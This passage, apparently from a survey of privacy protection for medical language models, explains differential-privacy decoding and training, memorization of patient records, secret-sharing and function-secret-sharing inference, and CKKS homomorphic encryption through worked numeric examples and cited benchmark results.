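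All these leakage figures come from an automatic judge, a small language model trained to decide whether an answer implies a given fact. On 350 answers from seven models, it caught 91% of the leaks that human raters saw and agreed with them on 75% of answers, while two raters agreed with each other on 85%. It tends to overcount, finding leaks in 64% of these answers where the raters found them in 47%. For GPT-5-nano, which gave the longest answers, it undercounted, finding leaks in 28% where the raters found them in 41%. The raters checked no noised answers, and the judge might miss a leak in a garbled sentence that a careful reader could still partly understand.

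The benchmark also counts a fact as leaked no matter who reads the answer. If the assistant mentions a patient's depression when she asks about her own recovery, that counts as a leak even though she learns nothing new, just as it would in a letter to her employer, where it would be a serious breach.

### Blending predictions made with and without the sensitive passages

Random replacement treats all tokens alike, including the many that reveal nothing about the patient. In *DP-Fusion*, Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025) instead limit how much the sensitive passages can change the model's prediction. In their example, a hospital rewrites its records once with this method and then lets an assistant use the rewritten versions. Later questions add nothing to the privacy loss because the assistant draws only on the rewritten text.

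A detector first marks the sensitive passages. For each new token, the model computes one set of probabilities from the full record, *p*, and another, *q*, from a copy with placeholders of equal length in place of those passages. The software samples the token from the blend

λ*p* + (1 − λ)*q*.

It chooses the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the blend within a fixed distance of *q*. The distance is the Rényi divergence of order 2,

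*D*₂(*P* ‖ *Q*) = log Σ *P*(*y*)² / *Q*(*y*),

where the sum runs over all tokens *y*, and the limit applies in both directions. The divergence never falls as λ grows, so the software can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search interval.

Suppose the teacher model assigns the patient's diagnosis, "porphyria", a 60% chance of being the next word given the full record and 0.1% given the redacted one, and treat all other words as a single alternative. With a limit of 0.01, the blend gives "porphyria" a 0.4% chance. With a limit of 5, the chance is 38%. With a limit of 10, the loosest setting, it would be the full 60%, the same as in an unprotected model, because the two predictions already lie within the limit.

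A test on 181 medical texts included these three limits. Sensitive passages made up 56% of all characters in the texts. The attacker tried to pick the true version of each hidden passage from five candidates. The total ε in the table comes from the paper's formula for a 200-token text, with a failure probability δ of 0.001.

| Text given to the attacker | Total ε for 200 tokens | Similarity to the original | Attacker's success |
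|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten from the redacted text | – | 0.50 | 11.9% |
| Blend, limit 0.01 | 11 | 0.50 | 8.3% |
| Blend, limit 5 | 2,007 | 0.63 | 12.1% |
| Blend, limit 10 | 4,007 | 0.83 | 17.4% |
| Rewritten from the full text | – | 0.84 | 69.1% |

At a limit of 10, the text keeps nearly all its content and few attacks succeed. But an ε of 4,007 guarantees nothing, so the only evidence of protection is that few attacks succeeded. Guessing among five candidates should succeed 20% of the time, and this attacker did worse than that on every text except the unprotected one, so a better attacker might well recover more. The strict limit gives a far stronger guarantee, but an ε of 11 is still weak, and the text is hardly more informative than simple redaction.

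Thareja and colleagues found that the blend produced far more fluent text than older methods on European court judgments, but its gain over plain redaction was again small. One of the older methods mixes the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, which gives nonsense words a real chance of being chosen at every step.

The guarantee applies only to passages that the detector marks. On the court judgments, the best of three detectors missed 3.9% of personal names and did worse on items such as case numbers. When that detector's markings replaced human ones, the attacker succeeded 38% to 43% of the time against the blend and 51% against redaction. The analysis also assumes that one group of marked passages reveals nothing about another. That assumption fails for the teacher's record if the detector puts her diagnosis in one group and givosiran in another. Putting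 everything sensitive into a single group avoids the problem and needs only two model passes per token, which can run at the same time.

### Patient records that a model memorizes

A model trained on a patient's record may reveal it even if nobody includes the record in the prompt. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale to predict diagnoses. This raised the share of correct first guesses from 48.6% to 54.8%. They then gave the model the opening of each training record and let it continue. Its outputs contained 3,192 pieces of protected health information that matched the source records, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names.

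How much of a record an attacker can extract depends on how much of it they already have. The model reproduced a run of 30 consecutive tokens in 2.3% of cases when given the first 50 tokens of a record, and in 28% when given the first 500. The untrained version also did so in 7% of cases with 500 tokens, presumably because of stock phrases. An outsider who has only the teacher's name has much less to work with than these tests assume.

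Li and colleagues left names and dates in the Yale records to measure the full extent of memorization. Removing these before training would help, but a manual review of 200 outputs found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as family relationships, alcohol use and treatments. Stopping the training early is not a reliable solution either, because memorization had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

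Smaller models also do this. In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 2019 model GPT-2 on radiology reports. When prompted with part of a report, the model gave the exact size of a finding, 24 × 17 mm. For some other prompts, it continued into the next patient's report.

### Training with noise

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. For each example in a batch, the software computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that the model fits that example better, and moves the weights along the average. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) changes this in two ways. It first shortens any gradient *g* that is longer than a set length *C*:

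*g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖ / *C*).

With *C* = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 is unchanged. The software then adds random noise in proportion to *C*, enough to mask any single example's contribution, and tracks the total privacy loss over all steps.

Training would then be nearly as likely to produce the same model if the teacher's record were left out. This protects her record if the hospital trained on it, but not the question she now types or a record that the assistant adds to the prompt. The guarantee also usually covers only one note. If she has ten notes from ten hospital visits, the bound on ε for all of them together is ten times as high.

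Clinical results vary widely. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models with a billion weights to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. Without privacy protection, the F1 score was 0.52. With DP-SGD, it fell to 0.26 at ε = 2 and 0.30 at ε = 6. They also trained two larger models privately, one to write artificial notes and one to label them, then trained the small model on the labelled notes. This scored slightly higher at ε = 6, with 0.33. Artificial notes alone gave 0.22 at every ε because the generated text lost too much clinical detail.

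Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a much smaller loss for labeling chest X-ray reports with 14 findings. They froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices (LoRA), reaching an F1 score of 0.89 at ε = 10. Without noise, LoRA scored 0.90 and training all the weights scored 0.96. Their task is easier, since a radiology report usually names the finding outright. The true ε may also be higher than 10, because the noise formula they print omits δ and the number of training steps, both of which affect the total privacy loss.

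Near-chance results from a simple attack are not enough to call a model safe. Dufour and Duncan tested whether an attacker could tell which notes had been in the training data, and found that the attack did no better than chance against any private model (areas under the curve of 0.49 to 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing). It reached only 0.57 against the model without noise, which suggests that the attack was weak. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, used a stronger attack, in which the attacker trains a similar model on similar data. At ε = 8, this attack averaged 0.73 on data unlike the model's original training text and 0.78 on data that resembled it. At ε = 0.1, it still reached 0.61 and 0.64. The data were emails, dialogues, books, code and German encyclopedia articles, so results may differ for clinical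 notes.

### Rare conditions

Noise in training does the most harm to patients like the teacher. Thousands of notes about high blood pressure push the weights in the same direction, so their sum stands out from the noise, but the sum of a handful of notes about porphyria does not. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives this effect of small numbers mathematically. It also shows that clipping shrinks gradients more for groups whose examples produce larger ones, which puts those groups at a further disadvantage. An unusual case that the model predicts badly may well produce such large gradients.

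The coding results show the pattern even among common diagnoses. Dufour and Duncan's model without privacy had an F1 score of 0.73 for high blood pressure, the most frequent code, and 0.53 for acid reflux, the tenth most frequent. The model trained on private artificial notes, the weakest of their methods, scored 0.59 and 0.23 on the same codes at ε = 6. They tested only the 50 most frequent codes, and acid reflux still had more than 5,000 training notes, so useful accuracy is unlikely for a disease with only five.

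Better tuning may recover some of the loss. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) re-examines an earlier finding that unequal losses arise mainly when engineers reuse settings from ordinary training, and tests whether it holds for both accuracy and other measures. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review of the medical studies, found that privacy can widen gaps between demographic groups unless developers work against it. But tuning cannot remove the limit that the privacy guarantee places on what a model learns from any one record. If a hospital has one patient with porphyria, a model that learned much about the disease from her record would reveal that the record was in the training data. The model would have to learn about porphyria from published guidelines and case reports, which it can memorize without harming her.

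## Splitting the computation among servers that do not pool their data

Secure multi-party computation hides the teacher's question without changing it, unlike noise, which makes the model answer a question she didn't ask. Her phone splits the question into random-looking pieces and sends each piece to a different server. The servers exchange messages to run the whole model on these pieces, then return pieces of the answer for her phone to put together. No server can read the question or the answer as long as the servers don't pool their pieces.

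### Splitting the number 7

The simplest way to split a number is additive secret sharing. All sums wrap around at a fixed size, like hours on a clock. If they wrap at 16, the phone can split 7 by drawing a first share at random, say 12, and calculating the second as 11, because 12 + 11 = 23 and 23 − 16 = 7.

Server A learns nothing about the secret from its share, 12, because all 16 possible values remain equally likely. The secret is 0 if the other share is 4, 1 if the other share is 5, and so on. Server B likewise learns nothing from its share, 11.

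The servers can add secrets without exchanging messages. If the phone also splits 5 into 14 and 7, server A adds 12 and 14 to get 10 (after wrapping), and server B adds 11 and 7 to get 2. Their results are shares of 12, which is 7 + 5. Multiplying a secret by a number that both servers have works the same way.

Real systems use much larger numbers. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) computes modulo 2⁶⁴ and reserves 18 binary digits for fractions, so it stores 1.5 as 1.5 × 2¹⁸, or 393,216.

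### Multiplying 3 by 5

Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂) contains the terms *x*₁*y*₂ and *x*₂*y*₁, and server A holds one factor of each while server B holds the other. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. The servers receive shares of all three in advance, but neither server has the numbers themselves.

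Take *x* = 3, *y* = 5 and the triple (2, 4, 8). Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*. The servers then send each other the results and add them up, which gives ε = *x* − *a* and δ = *y* − *b*. The product follows from

*xy* = *c* + ε*b* + δ*a* + εδ.

Both servers know ε and δ, so each can work out its part alone. Server A also adds the last term.

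| Modulo 16 | Server A | Server B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of *x* | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Shares of *y* | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Shares of *a* | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| Shares of *b* | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Shares of *c* | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Sent to the other server for ε | 4 | 13 | 1 |
| Sent to the other server for δ | 3 | 14 | 1 |
| Shares of *xy* | 4 | 11 | 15 |

Server A sees its own column, the 13 and 14 that server B sends, and the two sums of 1. It learns that *x* is one more than *a*. But *a* could be any number from 0 to 15, so *x* could be too.

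The servers must discard the triple afterwards. If they used the same *a* to hide a second secret *x*′, they could subtract one opened value from the other and learn *x* − *x*′. The triples can come from a dealer, a third party that prepares random numbers and never receives the question. Two servers can also make them together with cryptography that uses more resources.

### The matrix products in one layer

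Researchers usually test these methods on BERT, a 2018 model that classifies text but doesn't write answers. The larger version, BERT-large, has 24 layers and represents each token with 1,024 numbers. The teacher's phone would look up the 131,072 numbers for her 128 tokens and split each one. At eight bytes per number, it would send about one megabyte to each server.

Each layer starts by multiplying this matrix by the weights. If the weights are public, each server multiplies its own share by them and sends nothing. If the provider wants to keep the weights secret, it splits them too, and the servers need Beaver triples to do the multiplication.

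*LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) describes the version for whole matrices, in which *A* and *B* are random matrices and *C* is their product. Multiplying the question by one 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix involves 134 million products of single numbers. With a matrix triple, the servers open only about 1.2 million masked numbers, all in one round of messages, but they do about three times as many multiplications as an unprotected server. In attention, the product *QK*ᵀ always needs a triple, because both factors are private.

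Each product also has twice as many fractional digits as its factors, so the servers have to remove the extra ones. They can't simply drop the last digits of their own shares, because the shares may wrap around when added. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) notes that CrypTen, a widely used framework, does this, and that later research found the shortcut insecure. The exact method requires extra messages.

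### Softmax, GELU and normalization

Servers can only add and multiply shares, so they build every other function from these two operations. In CrypTen, an addition takes no rounds of messages, a multiplication takes one and a comparison takes seven, according to *MPCFormer* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022). A round can't start before the previous one has finished.

Softmax begins by finding the largest score in each row, which keeps the exponentials from overflowing. For a row of 128 scores, the servers can compare 64 pairs at once, then compare the larger scores in 32 pairs, and so on for seven stages. Each stage takes seven rounds, for a total of 49. Tang and colleagues measured a delay of almost 35 milliseconds between servers in Southern California and Seattle. With that delay, finding the maximum would take 1.7 seconds per layer, or 41 seconds for all 24 layers, however fast the servers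 are.

The servers then subtract the maximum, so no score is above zero, and compute the exponentials. PUMA uses

e^*x* ≈ (1 + *x*/32)³²,

which takes five squarings in a row. It sets the result to zero below −14, where the true value is too small for its 18 fractional digits. The servers add up the exponentials, compute one reciprocal per row and multiply every entry by it.

GELU is almost 0 below −4 and almost equal to *x* above 3, so PUMA uses 0 and *x* in those ranges and two polynomials in between. Its error never exceeds about 0.014. The servers compute every piece and multiply each by a secret 0 or 1. If they computed only the piece for the input's range, as an ordinary program would, their choice would reveal something about the input. Normalization needs only additions for the mean, but the remaining steps need a squaring, a reciprocal square root and further multiplications.

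Li and colleagues timed these steps on the smaller BERT-base with 512 tokens. The model took 59 seconds, compared with less than one second without protection. Sending data took 46 of those seconds: 34 for softmax, 10 for GELU and 2.5 for matrix products. Softmax would take a smaller share of the time for the teacher's question, which has a quarter as many tokens. This reduces the number of attention scores to a sixteenth, but the number of GELU inputs only to a quarter.

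Matrix products also took 36% to 51% of the running time and most of the energy in the models that Tang and colleagues tested.

### Converting to binary shares

The older way to compare numbers is to convert their shares into bits. With four binary digits, computers usually treat 0 to 7 as positive and 8 to 15 as negative, so the first digit is 0 for a positive number and 1 for a negative one. The shares of 5 were 14 and 7, or 1110 and 0111 in binary. Their first digits add up to 1. The remaining digits, 110 and 111 (6 and 7), add up to 13, which carries another 1 into the first place and makes it 0, so the number is positive.

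Neither server can work out the carry alone, because it depends on both shares. So each server splits the bits of its share into binary shares, which combine by exclusive-or (0 if the two bits are equal, 1 if they differ). The servers then run an addition circuit together on these shared bits. Every AND gate is a multiplication and needs its own one-bit triple and a message. The servers can handle 64 bits in about six stages by combining carries in pairs. Finally, they convert the sign back into an arithmetic share to multiply with it.

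### Function secret sharing

Function secret sharing moves most of this work to before the question arrives. A dealer splits the function instead of the input.

Suppose the servers hold shares of 5 and need to compute whether it is below 8. The dealer has drawn a random mask, 13, and given each server a share of it. The servers add their shares of 5 and 13 and open the sum, which wraps around at 16 to give 2. This number reveals nothing without the mask. In advance, the dealer has made a table with 16 entries, one for each number the servers might open. Entry 2 contains the answer for 2 − 13, which is 5 after wrapping, so the entry is "yes". The dealer has split every entry into two random bits and given each server one column of bits. Each server looks up entry 2 in its own column without sending any messages, and the two bits are shares of the answer.

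For numbers of realistic size, such as 50 bits, a full table would have about 10¹⁵ entries, too many to be practical. Function secret sharing compresses certain tables into short keys, which each server expands with a pseudorandom generator. For a function that is 1 at one secret point and 0 everywhere else, the formula that Gupta and colleagues use gives a key of about 5,800 bits for 50-bit inputs. Similar keys handle comparisons and lookups.

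The servers can use each key only once, for the same reason as a Beaver triple. A transformer looks up millions of values for each question, which uses up gigabytes of keys. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) point out in *Beyond Latency* that earlier work mostly reports the time after the question arrives and assumes that someone has already made, sent and stored enough keys. That assumption is reasonable for a service that can prepare keys at night, but not for one with a constant stream of questions.

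### Homomorphic encryption for the matrix products

In a hybrid system, the patient's device and the provider's server are the only two parties. They use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret shares for the rest of the computation.

The device encrypts the number 3 and sends it. The provider multiplies the encrypted number by its weight, 5, adds a random number, 9, and sends the result back. The device decrypts it and gets 24, which is 8 modulo 16. The provider keeps −9, which is 7 modulo 16. The two now hold shares of 15, which they use to compute the next nonlinear layer. The provider never shares its weights, even in split form, and the patient doesn't have to trust a second server or a dealer.

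Iron, the first such system for transformers, exchanged more than 100 gigabytes for a single BERT input, according to Gupta and colleagues. Its successors BOLT (2024) and BumbleBee (2025) reduced this traffic. BOLT replaces the nonlinear functions with polynomials, using different ones for different input ranges, and BumbleBee also compresses the encrypted data. Both assume that the two parties follow the protocol.

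Even so, the load is far too much for a phone. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran both systems on ordinary processors with a 128-token input to BERT. BOLT took five to six minutes and exchanged 58 gigabytes of data, and BumbleBee took almost five minutes. Ma and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with their own, which come from GPUs and a different kind of protocol. But changing the hardware would not reduce the 58 gigabytes, all of which the teacher's phone would have to send or receive.

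### From MPCFormer to FuseFSS

MPCFormer makes inference faster by changing the model. It replaces GELU with 0.125*x*² + 0.25*x* + 0.5, and the exponential in softmax with a square. These substitutes are crude (at *x* = 10, GELU is 10 and the formula gives 15.5), so the provider has to retrain the changed model to imitate the original. The user and the provider hold the shares, and a third party supplies the triples.

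PUMA leaves the model unchanged and uses three servers. It splits each secret into three shares and gives each server two of them. If the shares of 7 are 3, 9 and 11, the first server holds 3 and 9, the second 9 and 11, and the third 11 and 3. A product of two secrets has nine terms, and for each term at least one server holds both factors, so the servers can compute the terms without a Beaver triple. Each server then sends one message so that every server again holds two of the three shares of the result. The system is secure if all three servers follow the protocol and at most one is used to try to learn the secrets.

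Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, a text-generating model with seven billion weights. With an eight-token input, the model took 200 seconds to produce one token and 365 seconds to produce two.

Sigma, from 2024, replaced most of this messaging with function secret sharing and ran on GPUs. For GELU, it computes a simpler function, max(*x*, 0), and looks up the difference from GELU in a table. The difference is zero except near the origin, so the table needs only 256 entries. The client and the provider are the two parties, and a trusted dealer makes the keys. The dealer never receives the question, but it has every mask. If it gave the masks to either party, that party could subtract them from the opened numbers and read the whole computation.

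FuseFSS builds on Sigma. Previously, engineers wrote a separate protocol for each nonlinear function. Ma and colleagues noticed that nearly all these functions can be computed by finding the range that the input falls in and then applying a simple polynomial. Their compiler turns each function into one batch of comparisons and one table lookup. The lookup returns shares of the polynomial's coefficients, so neither server learns which range applied. Ma and colleagues compared FuseFSS with Sigma on BERT-large with an input of 128 tokens, the length of the teacher's question.

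| BERT-large, 128 tokens | Sigma | FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|
| Time after the question arrives | 4.03 s | 3.00 s |
| Data traffic | 2.83 GB | 2.38 GB |
| Size of the one-use keys | 48.8 GB | 37.1 GB |
| Time to make the keys | 3.21 s | 2.48 s |

FuseFSS takes a quarter less time, but the keys for one short question would still take up more than half the storage of a 64-gigabyte phone. The client therefore sends its shares to two servers, which run the computation. The weights are assumed to be public in the tests, so the results show the overhead of protecting the patient but not the provider.

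The three seconds also depend on a very fast connection. Ma and colleagues project 8.5 seconds on a local network and 23.4 seconds on a wider one with a round trip of 4 milliseconds. Under their formula, these projections imply about 2,200 rounds of messages for both systems, so FuseFSS reduces computation and data but hardly reduces the number of rounds.

### Servers that send false values

All the systems so far assume that every server follows the protocol. A malicious server could change the answer without anyone noticing. In the multiplication above, server B holds 11 as its share of 15. If it sends 12 instead, the result becomes 0. In a medical answer, such a change could turn a safe dose into a dangerous one.

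*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) protects a computation split among three servers, one of which may behave in any way. It attaches a tag to certain secrets, calculated by multiplying the secret by a hidden key. If the secret is 15 and the key is 3, the tag is 45, or 13 modulo 16. A server that adds 1 to the secret would also have to add 3 to the tag, but it doesn't know the key and has to guess. With numbers of realistic size, the guess would almost certainly be wrong.

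The servers also don't need a trusted dealer, because each makes keys for the other two, which check them before use. A key for one secret point should expand into a column with a single 1, so the two servers add their entries and stop unless the total is 1. They also check that the 1 is in the position the sender specified. Every pair of servers then runs the comparison, so at least one pair is honest.

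A comparison takes 18 rounds, regardless of the size of the numbers. Falcon, an earlier system with similar protection, needs 29 rounds for 32-digit numbers. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Mosformer ran 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than Falcon and Privformer, another malicious-secure system. The servers abort when a check fails, so a malicious server can still prevent the teacher from getting an answer.

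Few systems protect against servers that deviate from the protocol. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and found that most work assumes two parties who follow the protocol and uses models the size of BERT. *SMASH*, a malicious-secure framework published in 2026, targets larger models. The paper attributes the poor scaling of earlier systems to nonlinear steps whose traffic grows quadratically and to high-overhead conversions between types of shares.

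### Writing the answer

BERT processes the teacher's question in one pass, but a model that answers it needs 200 passes, one for each token. After each pass, either her phone or the servers must choose the next token without revealing it to the servers. If the phone chooses, the servers send it their shares of the scores, and it picks a token and splits it into new shares, which adds a round trip for every token. If the servers choose, they keep the token in shares and must look it up in the embedding table without knowing which row they need. PUMA does this by comparing the secret token with every entry in the vocabulary, which for LLaMA-7B means 32,000 comparisons per token.

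The KV cache also has to stay protected between passes. In a system based only on secret sharing, each server can keep its shares of the old keys and values. Hybrid systems must store them in a form that homomorphic encryption can reuse efficiently as the cache grows one token at a time. Das and colleagues describe encrypted generation as a new trend in 2026. CryptoGen, for example, combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing and reuses an encrypted cache.

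Another approach reduces the number of passes. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) uses speculative decoding, in which a smaller public model drafts several tokens and the protected model checks them all in one pass. Checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one because the number of rounds stays about the same. If the protected model accepted three tokens per pass on average, the teacher's answer would need 67 passes instead of 200.

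Many newer large models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and the choice of subnetworks could reveal what kind of word the token is. Das and colleagues name protected inference for such models as another trend of 2026.

### Who could run the servers

The protection depends on no single company controlling all the servers. Tang and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which several virtual machines in the cloud act as the parties. If one company controls all of them, it can read the shares in their memory, such as 12 on one machine and 11 on the other, and add them to recover the original value. The patient's question would then be hardly safer than if she had sent it in plain text, despite the thousands of rounds of messages between the machines. Renting the second machine from another cloud company doesn't help if the model's provider holds the passwords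 to both.

Extra servers don't necessarily help, either. In PUMA and Mosformer, any two of the three servers can reconstruct everything, so three pairs might collude, compared with one pair in a two-server protocol. A protocol with *n* additive shares is stronger because all *n* servers would have to collude, but it needs more communication.

A hospital is the most natural partner for questions from its own clinicians. It already has the patient's record, so it can act as the client in a two-party system and run one of the two machines. The provider would hold the other shares. The hospital could expose a question by handing over its shares, but it could just as easily hand over the record. The hospital needs a GPU, a fast connection and, for Sigma or FuseFSS, a dealer that both sides trust.

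The teacher is in a harder position when she asks on her own, because her phone can't do the work and she needs two organizations that won't combine their shares. Her hospital and the model's provider would be one such pair, though a contract between them might give them a reason to exchange data. Alternatively, a second cloud company could supply the machines, and a patient organization could hold the contract and the passwords. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) describes a related arrangement in which several organizations split their own models among the computing parties and combine the predictions. Several hospitals could run such a service together if no single one controlled enough of the servers to reconstruct the data.

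A health regulator could act as the dealer, and it has no commercial interest in the questions. But for BERT-large alone, it would have to produce and deliver 37 gigabytes of keys per question, and larger models need more. It might also have legal powers to demand data from the other parties, which it could then unmask because the dealer knows all the masks.

Separating the servers also slows the computation, and the fastest published results come from networks on which the servers are least likely to be independent. Huang and colleagues consider it hard to guarantee that servers won't collude if they are in the same building or belong to one provider, so they treat a wide-area connection with a 70-millisecond round trip as the normal case. On such a connection, the roughly 2,200 rounds in FuseFSS would take more than two and a half minutes for one pass through BERT-large, not counting the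 computation itself.

Operators can make later collusion harder by deleting their shares and masks after each answer. If one of two servers has deleted them, a court order or a break-in at the other yields only random numbers. But the patient can't check that the deletion happened. The tags in Mosformer reveal when a server sends a false value, but no protocol can detect an operator who follows every step and secretly gives the other operator a copy of their shares.

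## Computing on encrypted questions

With secret sharing, the patient relies on the operators' promise not to compare their shares. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) removes that reliance. She sends her encrypted question to a single server, and the only key that can decrypt it stays on her phone. If a court orders the provider to hand over her data, the provider can produce only ciphertexts, which are the data in encrypted form. However, the server has to do far more computation.

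In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the work between the phone and the server. The phone splits the question into tokens, looks up their embeddings, encrypts them and sends them with helper keys that let the server compute on the ciphertexts but not decrypt them. The server runs every layer of the model on the ciphertexts and returns an encrypted result, which the phone decrypts. Unlike in the hybrid systems, the phone does nothing while the server computes. The phone needs the embedding table, which for Llama-2-7B has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 260 megabytes at two bytes per number.

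The provider can use its own weights unencrypted and never has to send them to the patient, but it still learns how many tokens her question has. Fan and colleagues also assume a semi-honest server. A malicious server could run a cheaper model or return a wrong answer, and the encryption would not reveal this.

### Encrypting the number 1.5

Nearly all encrypted language models use CKKS, a 2017 scheme for approximate arithmetic named after its four inventors. The phone multiplies each number by a scaling factor Δ and rounds it to a whole number *m*. It then draws a large random number *a* and a small random error *e*, and uses its secret key *s* to compute

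*b* = −*a*·*s* + *m* + *e* (mod *Q*).

The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). To decrypt it, the phone computes

*a*·*s* + *b* = *m* + *e* (mod *Q*).

Suppose Δ is 100, *Q* is 100,000 and the secret key is 13. The phone turns 1.5 into 150. If it draws *a* = 40,321 and *e* = 2, then *b* is 75,979. Decryption gives 40,321 × 13 + 75,979 = 600,152, which is 152 modulo 100,000. Dividing by Δ gives 1.52.

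The error has turned 1.5 into 1.52, which CKKS treats like rounding. Real systems use a Δ of around a trillion, so the error affects only digits far after the decimal point. The scheme needs the error because, without it in *b*, an attacker who guessed a few of the encrypted numbers could solve for the key. In this small example an attacker could also try every key, but real keys are polynomials, typically with 65,536 coefficients, as are *a*, *b* and *m*.

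The server adds two encrypted numbers by adding their pairs. To multiply an encrypted number by one of the model's weights, it multiplies both halves of the pair. The table continues the example with a weight of 3, which the server also scales by 100.

| Step | *a* | *b* | Modulus | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted 1.5 | 40,321 | 75,979 | 100,000 | 152 (1.52) |
| Multiplied by 300 | 96,300 | 93,700 | 100,000 | 45,600 |
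| Rescaled | 963 | 937 | 1,000 | 456 (4.56) |

The product contains the factor Δ twice, so the server divides everything, including the modulus, by 100. This step, called rescaling, restores the original scale but leaves a modulus of only 1,000. A second multiplication by 300 would give 136,800, which is too large for that modulus. A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications it can still undergo. This ciphertext started at level 1 and is now at level 0.

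When the server multiplies two encrypted numbers, the product of *a*₁*s* + *b*₁ and *a*₂*s* + *b*₂ contains the square of the secret key, so the phone's usual formula can't decrypt it. The server uses one of the helper keys to convert the result back into an ordinary pair. This conversion, called key switching, is much slower than multiplying by a plain weight.

### Refreshing a ciphertext

Running a language model takes far more multiplications in a row than any practical modulus allows. When a ciphertext reaches level 0, the server can refresh it by bootstrapping.

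In the example, the server holds 963 and 937 with a modulus of 1,000. If it simply starts treating them as numbers with a much larger modulus, decryption gives 963 × 13 + 937 = 13,456. That is the right value, 456, plus 13 times the old modulus. The server has to remove the extra 13,000 without seeing it. Taking a remainder is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the server uses a polynomial that imitates a sine wave repeating every 1,000. The wave has the same height at 13,456 as at 456. Close to zero a sine wave is almost a straight line, so for values much smaller than the modulus its height is nearly proportional to the value itself. (456 would be too large for this.)

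Bootstrapping uses up many of the levels it restores. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), each bootstrapping uses 15 levels, eight to remove the multiples of the old modulus and seven to rearrange the data before and after that step, which leaves 13 for the model. On one A100, a data-center GPU from 2020, bootstrapping takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds the system needs for one layer.

### Packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext

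CKKS packs many values into each ciphertext, because it would be far too slow with only one. With the usual settings, a ciphertext has 32,768 slots. The server can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot. It can also rotate a ciphertext, which shifts every value by a chosen number of slots and wraps around at the end. To add two values in different slots of the same ciphertext, the server has to rotate first so that they line up.

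Suppose the server multiplies a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the encrypted vector (5, 6). It multiplies the diagonal (1, 4) by the vector, slot by slot, and gets (5, 24). It then rotates the vector to (6, 5) and multiplies that by the other diagonal, (2, 3), which gives (12, 15). Adding the two results gives (17, 39), the correct product.

Every rotation needs a key switch, so much of the research consists of finding layouts that avoid rotations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*, put one column of the matrix in each ciphertext, that is, one of the numbers that represent a token, for all tokens at once. Multiplying by the weights then takes no rotations at all, because the server only multiplies whole ciphertexts by single weights and adds them up. The layout also suits attention. If *q*ᵢ and *k*ᵢ are the columns of *Q* and *K*, the *j*-th diagonal of *QK*ᵀ is

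Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ⊙ Rot*ⱼ*(*k*ᵢ),

where ⊙ multiplies slot by slot and Rot*ⱼ* rotates by *j* places. The server can apply softmax to these diagonals directly and then multiply them by the columns of *V*, without rearranging anything in between.

With 128 tokens, however, a column fills only one slot in 256, and MOAI fills the rest with other people's questions. Zhang and colleagues report 2.36 minutes per input for BERT-base, but this is an average over a batch. At that rate, a full batch of 256 would take about ten hours, and nobody would get a result before it finished. Different patients also encrypt under different keys, so the server can't simply pack their ciphertexts together. The layout better suits a hospital that classifies thousands of its own notes overnight.

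### One layer of Llama

Llama-3-8B, a text-generating model with eight billion weights, has 32 layers and represents each token as 4,096 numbers. So the teacher's 128 tokens become 524,288 numbers, which fill 16 ciphertexts.

The first large step in a layer multiplies these ciphertexts by the weights to get *Q*, *K* and *V*. The weights are unencrypted, so the server avoids the slower multiplication of two ciphertexts, but it first has to encode the weights as polynomials. When Fan and colleagues adapted the layout of an earlier system, THOR, to Llama-3-8B, preparing the weights took 28 of the 44 seconds the server spent on matrix products in one layer. The layout tied each encoded weight to one position in the data, so the server needed 425,984 encoded pieces per layer. Their own system, Themis, reuses an encoded piece for several ciphertexts, which cut the time for all products with unencrypted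 weights from 41 seconds per layer to 5.

In attention, the server has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, first for *QK*ᵀ and then for the product with *V*. The softmax between these two steps is harder. Subtracting the largest score in each row would require comparisons, which CKKS doesn't offer. Themis instead subtracts a fixed upper bound that its designers measured beforehand on sample texts. Softmax gives the same result whichever bound is chosen, as long as the same number is subtracted from every score.

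The server then divides the scores by a power of two, so that a simple polynomial can approximate the exponential, and corrects for the division afterwards. The correction uses the identity

softmax(2*x*)ᵢ = softmax(*x*)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(*x*)ⱼ².

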